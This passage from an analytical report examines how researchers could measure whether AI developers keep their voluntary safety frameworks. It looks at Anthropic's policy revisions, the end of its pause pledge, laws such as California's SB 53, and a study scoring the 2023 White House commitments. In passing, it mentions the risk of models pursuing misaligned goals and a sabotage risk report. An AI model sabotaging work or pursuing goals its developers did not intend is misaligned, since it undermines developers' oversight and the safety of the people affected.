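AP is the actual performance, NR is what would have happened with no regime, and CO is the "collective optimum", the best result the parties could have achieved together. E is 0 if the regime made no difference and 1 if it achieved the collective optimum. In this example, the collective optimum is testing 100% of releases. Company B, which tests 70%, scores about 0.63 if it would otherwise have tested 20%, but only 0.25 if it would otherwise have tested 60%. Company A, which tests 90%, scores 0 if it would have done so anyway and 0.75 if competition would have driven it down to 60%.

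So the score can depend more on the counterfactual than on anything a researcher observes. The example is also easy, because a share of releases is simple to count. If the outcome were the risk of a catastrophe, all three quantities would be rough estimates. Young calls the measure attractive in concept but hard to put into practice.

The political scientist Breitmeier separates problem-solving from goal attainment. A developer chooses the goal in its own framework and may choose an easy one, so goal attainment can be a poor measure of problem-solving, even though it is a convenient outcome to use because the goals are already written down.

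### Effects that all three can miss

Howse and Teitel doubt that any of these outcomes captures why international law matters. In their view, compliance researchers assume a rule has a settled meaning, when much of what happens to a rule depends on who interprets it and how. They consider even a change of conduct that furthers the rule's purposes too narrow a test.

They describe several other effects. International law can shift influence from diplomats and military planners to lawyers and judges. States and companies may bargain with the rules in mind without simply following them. Businesses may use the rules, whether or not governments have implemented them, as benchmarks for choosing suppliers, deciding whom to lend to, or designing ships and aircraft. Some effects are unwelcome. In the Balkans, for instance, people came to identify resolving the conflict with prosecuting war criminals,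 and paid relatively little attention to local truth commissions and rebuilding civil society.

Safety frameworks have already had at least one effect of this kind. Stelling and colleagues describe how legislators have begun to build on them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to supply a framework to regulators, and California requires large developers to publish one. Companies that wrote early frameworks may therefore have influenced what the law now requires of others, and a study of those companies' own conduct would miss this. There could also be a parallel to the Balkans. Most frameworks concentrate on a few known dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and contain almost no commitment to look for unknown ones. Regulators who start from the frameworks may overlook unknown dangers too.

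This approach is hard to test. A researcher with such a long list of possible effects will nearly always find one, and so could rarely conclude that an instrument had failed. Howse and Teitel also quote the political scientist John Ruggie, who held that the reasons states give for their behaviour, and how other states respond, may reveal more about a regime than the behaviour itself. This is less convincing for companies, which can easily produce explanations. A study of frameworks should include effects on law and on other companies, but as additions to a main outcome that the study could fail to find.

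### What is a framework for?

A developer might publish a framework to improve its own risk management, to let the public hold it to account, or to reduce risk directly. Each aim suggests a different outcome for a study to measure.

Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks are better understood as tools for "internal iteration" than for external accountability. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" leave regulators with little to verify. Developers also tend to promise safeguards they have yet to develop, which nobody can assess in advance.

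For a framework that is mainly an experiment, strict compliance is a poor outcome. A developer that discovers one of its tests is useless should replace it, and a researcher who counted the replacement as a breach would be penalising the company for learning. A better outcome would be whether the developer learned something important and changed its practice accordingly. Young notes that people often overlook the knowledge that environmental regimes generate, so there is precedent for treating learning as an achievement. But a company could also say it removed an expensive safeguard because of a lesson learned. To tell the difference, a researcher needs to see the evidence the company had when it made the change, not a justification it wrote afterwards.

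If a study's aim is accountability, compliance is the natural outcome, and the law increasingly treats compliance as what matters. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, although when Stelling and colleagues wrote in December 2025, it was still unclear what would count as a violation. The fines could also distort measurements of compliance. Governments around the North Sea promised less when their promises were binding, and developers may do the same once a broken promise can cost them money. Compliance would then rise because the promises were easier to keep, so a study comparing compliance before and after the law should check whether the frameworks became less stringent.

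If the aim is to reduce risk, the researcher has to ask whether the safeguards made a catastrophe less likely, since neither learning nor compliance is enough.

It is usually better to choose the outcome according to the purpose of the study than according to the developer's aim. Young warns that the founders of a regime may have unstated goals, and the same could be true of a company that publishes a framework partly to head off regulation. A legislator can also hold a developer to a document that the developer wrote as an experiment.

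| Purpose of the study | Most suitable outcome | What compliance alone would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a developer to its word | Compliance with the text in force at the time | Whether the promise was worth much |
| Comparing instruments, such as frameworks and laws | Change in conduct, on the same scale for each instrument | Whether one instrument asks for less than another |
| Deciding whether to legislate | Change in conduct, together with the risk that remains | Whether companies promised only what they already did |
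| Judging present danger | The current level of risk, whatever its cause | Whether the safeguards work, and what other developers do |

Legislators are the most likely to misread a compliance rate. Low compliance may suggest that companies need a legal duty, but high compliance may suggest the same if the promises required no extra effort. Even a good estimate of what frameworks have changed would not show that a law would change more. Young finds that the evidence does not support the common belief that states comply better with legally binding agreements. That finding may not apply to companies, because a legislature can fine them without their consent.

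By contrast, a researcher does not need a counterfactual to judge present danger. A government that wants to know how easily someone could misuse today's models does not need to know whether their filters exist because of a framework, a lawsuit or a conscientious engineer.

### One commitment, four variables

Meta's clause on high-risk models illustrates these choices. Suppose a model reaches the high level because it could help someone build a biological weapon. A researcher could construct four variables from this clause.

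| Variable | What to record | Unit | Time window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Whether Meta had defined, implemented and validated sufficient mitigations before release | Each release of a model at the high level | From the day the model reaches that level to its release |
| Conduct | The tests, safeguards and delays that Meta applied, minus those it would have applied without the clause | Each of Meta's most capable models, whatever its rating | From at least a year before Meta adopted the clause to several years after |
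| Risk | The probability that someone uses the model to cause a biological catastrophe, with and without the clause | Each model, per year of availability | From release until nobody can use the model |
| Harm | Deaths and injuries from biological attacks in which the model helped | Each attack, anywhere in the world | Decades |

Meta's own ratings determine which models a researcher counts when measuring compliance. If a company releases five models, rates two as high and gives both validated filters, its compliance is two out of two. If an outside evaluator then shows that a third model, released without filters, should also have been rated high, compliance falls to two out of three. A researcher should therefore check the ratings of all five models, because otherwise a company could improve its score by testing badly.

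How long a study must track compliance depends on the meaning of "deploy". If it means only the act of release, Meta has kept its promise once it releases a properly protected model. If it includes keeping the model available, Meta would break the promise by weakening the filters a month later, so the researcher would have to follow the model for as long as people can use it.

A study of conduct should start measuring before the clause exists, so that there is earlier behaviour to compare with. It should also run for several years. Young notes that Europe's regime for cross-border air pollution was slow to take effect but became more effective with time, while the regime for North Pacific fur seals succeeded at first and later declined. A study that covered only the first few years of each would have misjudged both.

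The window for risk can be very long. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, so the risk continues after the company withdraws the model. The clause's effect on risk also depends on whether attackers can turn to an equally capable model without safeguards.

People ultimately care about harm, but catastrophes are too rare for a count of them to be much use in judging a single clause. A researcher who waited for that count to change would also learn the answer too late to help.

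## What counts as keeping a promise that is vague or later rewritten?

Compliance with Meta's clause on high-risk models was fairly easy to measure because the example assumed that the wording stayed the same and that someone could tell which mitigations were "sufficient". In real frameworks, many clauses are so vague that no conduct could violate them, others depend on what rival companies release, and the developer can rewrite any of them.

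### Wording that nothing can breach

Developers often mention testing by outsiders without quite promising it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes three frameworks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind plan to use external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI will work with third parties "when available and feasible". If Google DeepMind released a model that no outsider had tested, it could say that outside testing had not been appropriate, and a researcher could not refute this from the framework's text.

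OpenAI's phrase is slightly easier to check, because a researcher could find out whether a qualified tester had offered to examine the model and had time to do so before release. Even "as appropriate" would become checkable if internal records showed that the company's staff had considered an outside test appropriate and managers had skipped it. Vague wording is therefore a bigger obstacle for researchers who have only the published text.

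Stelling and colleagues found discretionary phrases even in clauses on actions as serious as pausing development, and often could not tell who made the final decision. Developers were clearer about procedure. Ten of the twelve frameworks received at least half marks for describing how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model. A study that scores only the checkable clauses will therefore tend to measure procedure, such as whether a report reached the board. It should at least state how many clauses it left out.

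Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from May 2025 to February 2026, the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, would decide what an unclear clause meant. The company would follow their judgement and try to clarify the text in the next update. This is reasonable for running a company, where somebody has to decide before the next release. But a researcher who adopted their interpretation would be letting the company judge its own compliance. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, disputes about compliance went to a meeting of all the parties.

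Precise wording makes breaches easier to find, and the developer may then remove that wording. In October 2024, Anthropic reported several small failures to follow the first version of its policy. For example, it finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques. The revision it published at the same time extended the deadline to six months. It also made several exact requirements more general, including a sixfold safety margin between current models and a dangerous threshold. Anthropic said that the short deadline had led to rushed testing, and that the science of evaluation was too immature to support an exact margin. Both reasons may be good, but a researcher might still find fewer breaches after 2024 simply because the policy had fewer clauses that Anthropic could clearly break.

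### Promises that depend on competitors

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that Meta and OpenAI define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have already deployed. The argument for this rests on marginal risk, the risk that one company's model adds to what other models already pose. If an equally dangerous model is freely available, withholding a second one may prevent little harm.

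Anthropic's clause of this kind has broadened over time, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research institute GovAI. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, it could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Since 2026, Anthropic has started with weaker safeguards and promised stronger ones only if it has a clear lead or its competitors adopt them too, whereas it previously started with strong safeguards that it might lower if rivals did not match them.

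Scoring such a clause requires evidence about other companies that even the developer may not have. Anthropic concedes in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it will often lack the information to know whether one of the policy's competitor scenarios applies, and will have to use its best judgement. One of its duties to delay a model ends when it no longer believes that it has a significant lead, so an outsider could find a breach only by showing what the company believed.

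Companies with such clauses could all comply while their safeguards got weaker. Suppose three developers each promise to match the weakest safeguards on any comparable model. If a newcomer then releases a comparable model with no safeguards, all three can remove theirs and still keep their promises, even though doing so increases the danger. A study should therefore record how much protection each clause required on a given date, as well as whether the company provided it.

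Some duties attached to these clauses are easier to check. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, must approve the relevant risk report. The company must also describe how its safeguards compare with those of competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. Someone with access to the approvals and the unredacted report could confirm that Anthropic met these duties without deciding whether the argument was right.

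### Nine versions in under three years

Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. The table lists changes that affect how a researcher would score compliance. It is based on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4, and on the history of the competitor clause. "ASL-3" is Anthropic's name for a set of safeguards it requires, for instance, once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training produce biological weapons.

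| Date | Version | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Longer interval between evaluations, fewer exact testing rules, a wider competitor clause, new internal reports | Mostly looser |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | A new threshold for help to state weapons programmes, but no more promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Mixed |
| May 2025 | 2.2 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
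| February 2026 | 3.0 | No general pledge to pause, but regular public risk reports and safety goals | Looser on pausing, tighter on disclosure |
| April 2026 | 3.2 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an external review and must approve the reviewers | Tighter |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | Fully unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance, and Anthropic must disclose each redaction | Mixed |

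The last column involves judgement, and Anthropic might dispute some of it. For example, it defended the May 2025 change by arguing that the main biological threat came from large numbers of users getting around its filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk. That is plausible, but Anthropic first activated the ASL-3 safeguards that month. A study that began with their activation would find the company complying with the standard but would not show that Anthropic had just narrowed it.

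Anthropic appears often here partly because it keeps old versions of its framework online and explains its changes, which makes its retreats easier to find than other companies'. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened commitments without clear justification. They warn that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weaker promise when a company publishes no change log. Google DeepMind issued a new edition of its framework in 2026, while the OpenAI text that Charnock and colleagues quote is from 2025. Comparing how often companies revise their frameworks would require archived copies from all of them, because a count based on change logs would make companies look less reliable the more openly they report changes.

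### The end of Anthropic's pause pledge

In version 2.2, Anthropic publicly promised not to train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. If it could not provide the required safeguards in time, it would first try interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights. It would also pause training any equally capable model until the required security was in place.

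Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, contains no general promise of this kind. Anthropic commits to delay a model only if the model could speed up AI progress dramatically and either Anthropic is clearly in the lead or all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. In April it added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. It now writes that it "would strongly consider" doing so, but it is hard to imagine how it could breach such a statement.

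Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required at least enough security to protect against theft by hostile states for any model that could dramatically accelerate AI development. Version 3.0 only recommends this level of security, as a measure for the whole industry. In a close race, Anthropic could now train such a model with weaker security and still comply with its policy. However, it did not lower any safeguard already in place, and it promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do.

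Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also argued that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high. Governments had acted slowly, and some of the safeguards Anthropic had planned for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve. It could have defined those safeguards to be easy to meet, but it thought this would betray the spirit of the policy.

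Williams and Freund describe another of Anthropic's reasons. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. A strict rule can therefore produce a good compliance record and a misleading picture of risk, which matters for anyone who uses a company's own threshold decisions as data.

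Critics objected most to the loss of trust. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change "broke promises that many people relied upon" in making important decisions. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, since admitting to high risk in a report will attract less scrutiny than breaking a pledge to pause. Other companies may also use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding comparable transparency. Even so, Williams and Freund came to view the update more favourably than they had at first. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a commitment that the company would not follow.

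### Amending a promise and breaking it

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and that it had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But he admitted that readers could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". Williams and Freund add that Anthropic failed to correct this impression.

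Karnofsky's defence works better against the charge of non-compliance than against the charge of breaking faith. Under version 2.2 of the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to propose any change, the board had to approve it after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic had to publish the new text before it took effect. If Anthropic took these steps, the amendment complied with the policy, but it may still have wronged people who had joined or supported the company because of the pledge.

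The competitor clause is weaker support for the change than it may seem. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival's conduct met certain conditions, but Anthropic then had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In Version 3.0, Anthropic removed the general pledge without waiting for those conditions to be met. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful developers went ahead, had not yet arisen. The change therefore looks like an ordinary use of any developer's power to amend its own voluntary framework.

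### One release, two readings

Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model, shows how the same text can support different verdicts on a release. Version 2.2, which was still in force, set a threshold for models able to "fully automate" the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to make a written case that identified the main risks from the model pursuing misaligned goals (ones its developers did not intend) and explained how the company had reduced those risks to acceptable levels.

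On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold. On that reading, the company did not have to make such a case, and it complied. It still published a sabotage risk report on the model, as it had promised when it released an earlier model.

A stricter reading relies on the policy's rule that Anthropic would "act as though the model has surpassed" a threshold if it could not show that the model was sufficiently far below it. In the same announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. A sceptic could argue that a doubtful assessment does not meet the policy's standard. Anthropic would then have had to produce the written case, and its compliance would depend on whether its sabotage report contained everything required in such a case.

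The first reading seems more natural if Anthropic honestly concluded that the model was below the threshold, since difficult does not mean impossible. But the text does not specify how much confidence is enough. A researcher could reasonably record the release as "compliant on the developer's reading, disputed on a stricter one" and report the overall compliance rate with and without such cases.

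Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced this threshold with a higher one, which a model would reach if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic had found the old threshold hard to apply, but the new one was also difficult. The company clarified it in April and revised it in July to specify that a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes, so that overall progress did not accelerate. A study that coded every model as above or below "the AI research threshold" would combine results from several different tests.

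### Which version should a researcher score?

Whether Anthropic met its deadline for evaluations can depend on which version of its policy is applied. In 2024, Anthropic finished an evaluation three days after the end of a three-month interval, and then extended the interval to six months. Suppose that it finished the next evaluation five months later, and that nothing else in the policy required an earlier one. That evaluation would be late under the original interval but on time under the revised one.

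| Coding rule | Evaluation three days late | Evaluation after five months | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in force at the time | Breach | Kept | Compliance improved |
| Original text | Breach | Breach, by about two months | Compliance got worse |
| Newest text, applied to all years | Kept | Kept | Anthropic always complied |
| Text in force, with stringency recorded | Breach of a three-month limit | Kept a six-month limit | Compliance improved after the limit doubled |

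The mistake in the third row is easy to make because a researcher who downloads only the current framework will apply it to earlier conduct. That researcher would also miss a breach that the company itself reported.

If the purpose is to hold a company to its word, scoring against the text in force is fairest, because staff could not have followed rules that did not yet exist or no longer did. But it rewards a developer that misses a target and then relaxes it. Scoring against the original text removes this reward and suits the narrower question of whether a company has retreated from what it first told the public, but it treats a first draft as a permanent standard. In 2024, Anthropic replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy with tests it considered stronger. It acknowledged that the old policy could be read as requiring an amendment first, so a strict coder might have marked an improvement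 as a breach.

Most studies would do best to score conduct against the text in force and record separately how much each version demands. The wording alone does not determine how stringent a version is, because if Anthropic would have tested every three months anyway, doubling the interval changed nothing in practice. A coder can still record what triggers each duty, what the company must do and by when, which exceptions apply, and who decides.

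These records should stay separate for each clause. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised less about pausing and more about disclosure, and averaging the two might make it seem that little had changed. The pause pledge also shows why a compliance rate alone is not enough. If the conditions for a pause never arise, a developer complies equally well with or without a pledge to pause, so dropping the pledge would not change the rate.

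The coder should also record when a revision was made relative to the events it affected. Timing alone doesn't prove a motive, but relaxing a rule weeks before a release, rather than years before any model comes close to triggering it, gives a reason to ask what evidence the company had at the time.

### When laws refer to the frameworks

Several laws now give these texts legal consequences, though they do so in different ways.

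| Law | What it requires |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish a framework that also covers models they use internally, and can be fined for violating it |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Companies that sign the code must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, and ensure that qualified independent evaluators test their models |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most advanced models must create and publish a framework for catastrophic risks |
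| Illinois' SB 315 | Large developers must publish a framework, describe in it how they use third parties to assess risk, and hire an independent auditor every year |

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the California law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law's fines make vague wording a much more serious problem. To fine a company for using no outside testers, a prosecutor would have to prove that outside testing had been "appropriate". The European approach depends less on the company's wording, because the code sets criteria for what a framework must contain.

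The Illinois audit covers compliance with "the requirements of this Section", as Charnock and colleagues quote the bill. How far an auditor would check a company's own promises therefore depends on how far that section requires the company to keep them. An audit that only confirmed that the company had a framework with the right headings would reveal little about its conduct.

The legally enforceable document may also differ from the one the public knows. Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory duties. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company explained that it wanted to keep that policy focused on the risks it considers most important and deal with differing legal requirements elsewhere. A researcher studying compliance in California would have to establish which document counts as the company's framework under SB 53, because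 breaking a promise in the better-known policy may carry no fine.

### Do developers promise less when promises are enforceable?

If parties tend to write rules they expect to meet, fining developers for breaking their own frameworks should make them write those frameworks more cautiously. So far there is only weak evidence that this has happened.

California passed SB 53 in 2025, and Anthropic dropped its pause pledge early the next year. The company moved its more ambitious plans into a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". In this respect, Anthropic resembles the governments around the North Sea, which set themselves harder targets when the targets were not legally binding.

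But Anthropic began to loosen its policy well before SB 53 existed. In October 2024 it lengthened its testing interval and widened its competitor clause. It cited competition, uncertain tests and slow governments as its reasons for version 3.0, and did not mention fear of fines. If regulators enforce the separate compliance framework instead of the Responsible Scaling Policy, SB 53 also gave Anthropic less reason to weaken that policy. The company has since tightened parts of it, for example by giving the Trust power over external reviews.

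A more direct test would be to compare Anthropic's two documents clause by clause. If Anthropic consistently promised less in the compliance framework than in the voluntary policy on the same subject, that would suggest that legal liability makes the company cautious. If it consistently promised more in the framework, that would mean the law had led Anthropic to make promises it was unwilling to make on its own. The comparison should also cover developers that keep a single document for both purposes, because they cannot be cautious towards the regulator without also promising the public less.

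## What have studies of developers' compliance found?

The most detailed study of whether AI companies keep voluntary promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It scored all sixteen companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments, which came before most companies had a safety framework. The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%.

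A company could lose a point either by failing to act or by failing to publish proof that it had acted, so the scores do not show that the companies broke almost half of their promises.

### How the scoring worked

Most of the eight commitments are too broad to mark simply as kept or broken, so Wang and colleagues divided them into 30 narrower indicators based on the commitments' wording. For example, the seventh commitment, on research into social risks, became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy and protects children. They gave each of sixteen companies a yes or no on every indicator, making 480 judgements in total.

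A company earned a point if the researchers found enough evidence in its own published documents to show that it had done what the indicator described. It got zero if the documents fell short or if there were none. The researchers ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis, so each company controlled its own score through what it published. They counted evidence up to 31 December 2024. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked only at the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Meta's Llama 3.3.

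Two of the four researchers scored all 480 pairs independently, giving a source and a quotation for each score. When they disagreed, the whole team discussed the case and decided the score. The companies earned 256 of the 480 points, or 53.3%, as reported in the results of the published conference paper. The figure is 54% in the paper's abstract and 52% on the conference's web page, but neither matches the full table of scores.

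### Which companies and promises did well?

Six companies scored above 60%: OpenAI, Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%), and Amazon and Meta (both 66.7%). They were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of advanced AI. Members averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Membership itself could raise a company's score slightly, because the researchers accepted the Forum as a channel for sharing safety information. This was worth at most two of the 30 points, or about 7 of the 34 percentage points between the two groups' averages.

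The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, while the eight that joined in September averaged 44.6%. The two-month gap probably explains little of the difference, since both groups had more than fifteen months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, part of their high average is a selection effect. Inflection, with 36.7%, was the only early signatory outside the Forum, so the study cannot separate the effects of signing early, belonging to the Forum and company size.

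| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and other marks of origin | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on social risks | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing safety information | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find flaws) | 3 | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
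| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The two figures for model weight security differ because of Palantir, a data analytics company. The researchers did not consider Palantir a frontier model developer, and in their full table they gave it all three points by default. Those points raise the average from 17% to 22.9% and reduce the number of companies with zero from eleven to ten. The published abstract gives the figures without them.

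Both figures are low, but they are weak evidence of bad security, because companies have good reason not to describe their defences to potential thieves. Wang and colleagues accept this, but reply that for each of the three indicators at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably disclose more without helping an attacker. The commitment, which covers unreleased weights, also fits some signatories poorly. Stability AI, which scored zero, openly releases its models' weights.

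Watermarking has the opposite problem, because half of the companies had no flagship model that generated sound or images and received full marks by default. The other eight averaged about 84%, which was still the best result for any commitment.

Such default points can change a company's score considerably. Seven of Palantir's 14 points in the full table are default points. Without those seven indicators, Palantir would have scored 7 out of 23, or 30%, instead of 47%.

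The scoring was probably too strict for one commitment, in which companies promised either to set up rewards for people who report flaws or to include AI systems in their existing reward programmes. Wang and colleagues made each alternative a separate indicator, so Adobe, which extended an existing programme to its image generator, got one point out of two, although it had arguably done all it promised. Eight companies had done at least one of the two things, so counting either as full compliance would raise the average for this commitment from 34% to 50%.

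### What does a yes or no leave out?

An indicator that records only whether a company does something, such as testing its models, gives the same score for minimal work as for thorough work. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, an article from the first anniversary of the commitments, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta all rewarded people for reporting flaws but excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The article also cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into a single week.

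Wang and colleagues also gave companies credit for helpful actions even if they did other things that worked against them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partnered with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers chose this lenient rule because the White House had not defined what protecting children required, and they doubt that such vague commitments mean much.

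A company could also earn a point without doing anything new. The researchers set their automated search to look for actions since the beginning of 2023, six months before any company had signed. Salesforce earned its point for protecting children because of its role in an industry task force, for which the study cites a source from 2019. Every company reported what its models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market incentives. The scores therefore measure compliance and provide almost no evidence about effectiveness. The researchers recommend that companies report on each commitment six months after making it, partly to clarify what they would have done anyway.

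Weighting every indicator equally creates another problem. Public reporting has seven indicators and model weight security has three, so public reporting counts for more than twice as much. A company could publish nothing about protecting its weights and still score 90%. Training courses for students and workers count as much as a programme to detect employees who might steal a model, which few people worried about catastrophes would accept. Weighting the eight commitments equally instead lowers the average to 49% and moves Microsoft (74%) ahead of Google (72%). This still does not weight commitments by the danger they address, which would require a separate judgement about risk.

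### How much do the scores depend on the coders?

The two coders initially agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 75.6%, which Wang and colleagues call substantial agreement. It is less impressive than it sounds. If each coder awarded points at the final rate of 53.3%, they would have agreed about half of the time by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for this, would then be

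(0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51

where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The coders disagreed on an average of about seven indicators per company, while OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is a single indicator. The difference between OpenAI and Apple is far too large for coding disputes to explain, but the order of companies with similar scores means little.

Some of the final scores look inconsistent too. Stability AI received the point for reporting its model's limitations because its documentation "describes some limitations", but OpenAI did not, because its report on o1 was not comprehensive. Each decision is defensible alone, but they apply different standards.

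Stein-Perlman and the coders even disagreed about a fact. He said that OpenAI's reward programme excluded problems with its models, contrary to the commitment, but Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI the point for having extended the programme to such problems. They cite a page from 2023, before Stein-Perlman spoke, so a later policy change would not explain the disagreement.

The companies read some commitments more generously than the coders did. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations, but the coders counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Without an agreed standard of proof, a company and a researcher can agree on what the company did but disagree about whether it kept its promise.

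### Counting silence as failure

The largest problem with these scores is that they depend on how researchers treat indicators that a company has published nothing about. For example, a company's documents might show that it met 16 of the 30 indicators and failed to meet 4, but contain nothing about the other 10.

| Treatment of the ten silent indicators | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, as Wang and colleagues do | 16 / 30 | 53% |
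| Leave them out | 16 / 20 | 80% |
| Count them as met | 26 / 30 | 87% |

The company's true compliance rate is between 53% and 87%, and its documents don't contain enough information to narrow the range. The 80% in the middle row assumes that the company complies at the same rate where it discloses nothing as where it does disclose. That assumption is doubtful because companies have an obvious reason to publish their successes and keep quiet about their failures.

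Even the lower limit of 53% depends on the company's documents being truthful. If two of the 16 documented claims were false, the limit would fall to 47%. Wang and colleagues checked whether a company's statements were sufficient to meet an indicator, but they could not check the statements against its conduct.

Two companies that behave identically can therefore get very different scores. If both meet 24 indicators but one documents all of them and the other only 16, they score 80% and 53%. The second company could gain 27 points by publishing more, without changing anything else. A researcher who scored it before and after a new transparency law might mistake better disclosure for better safety.

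Adobe's results illustrate this problem. The coders found that Adobe met 11 of the 30 indicators, gave specific reasons for rejecting 9, and wrote "no relevant evidence found" for the other 10. Adobe's score is 37%, but if it had met those 10 without disclosing it, the true figure would be 70%. The upper limit might be higher, because some of the specific rejections were also based on missing information. For instance, Adobe tests its image generator internally but lost the point because it was unclear which risks the tests covered.

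In their defence, Wang and colleagues argue that the companies' obligations to the public included disclosure. The companies made the commitments publicly, have spoken in favour of transparency, and signed a document that listed public trust as one of its three goals. People who cannot find out what a company did have little reason to trust it more. The researchers concede that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, promised publication.

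That concession suggests a way to narrow the range. Three of Adobe's ten silent indicators are promises to publish something, such as the results of its safety evaluations. If Adobe really published none of these things, it broke all three promises, and its upper limit falls from 70% to 60%. If three of the hypothetical company's ten silent indicators were also promises to publish, its range would narrow to 53–77%. For the remaining indicators, silence is a good reason to criticise a company's accountability, but it doesn't show what the company did. A study could report both limits and a separate disclosure score for every company.

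The argument that silence is itself a breach would be stronger for the commitments companies made at Seoul. DailyAI's *Tech companies across the globe commit to fresh set of voluntary rules* (2024) reports that the signatories promised to "provide public transparency" about how they carried out their commitments. The promise has exceptions for information that would increase risk if disclosed, or whose commercial sensitivity outweighs the benefit to society. A developer could invoke these exceptions for much of its security work.

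### Promises about elections

In February 2024, 27 AI companies and online platforms signed an accord against deceptive AI content in elections. They made eight pledges, including to detect such content, label it and educate the public about it. A year later, the Brennan Center for Justice, a US policy institute, reviewed what the companies had reported in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). It accepted every claim as true without trying to verify any.

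The companies had three opportunities to report. About 85% gave some information to Senator Mark Warner, who had written to ask about their progress. Fewer than half submitted an update for the accord's website, and only twelve answered the Center's own request. On average, companies discussed 66.4% of the pledges in their reports, which does not show how many they kept.

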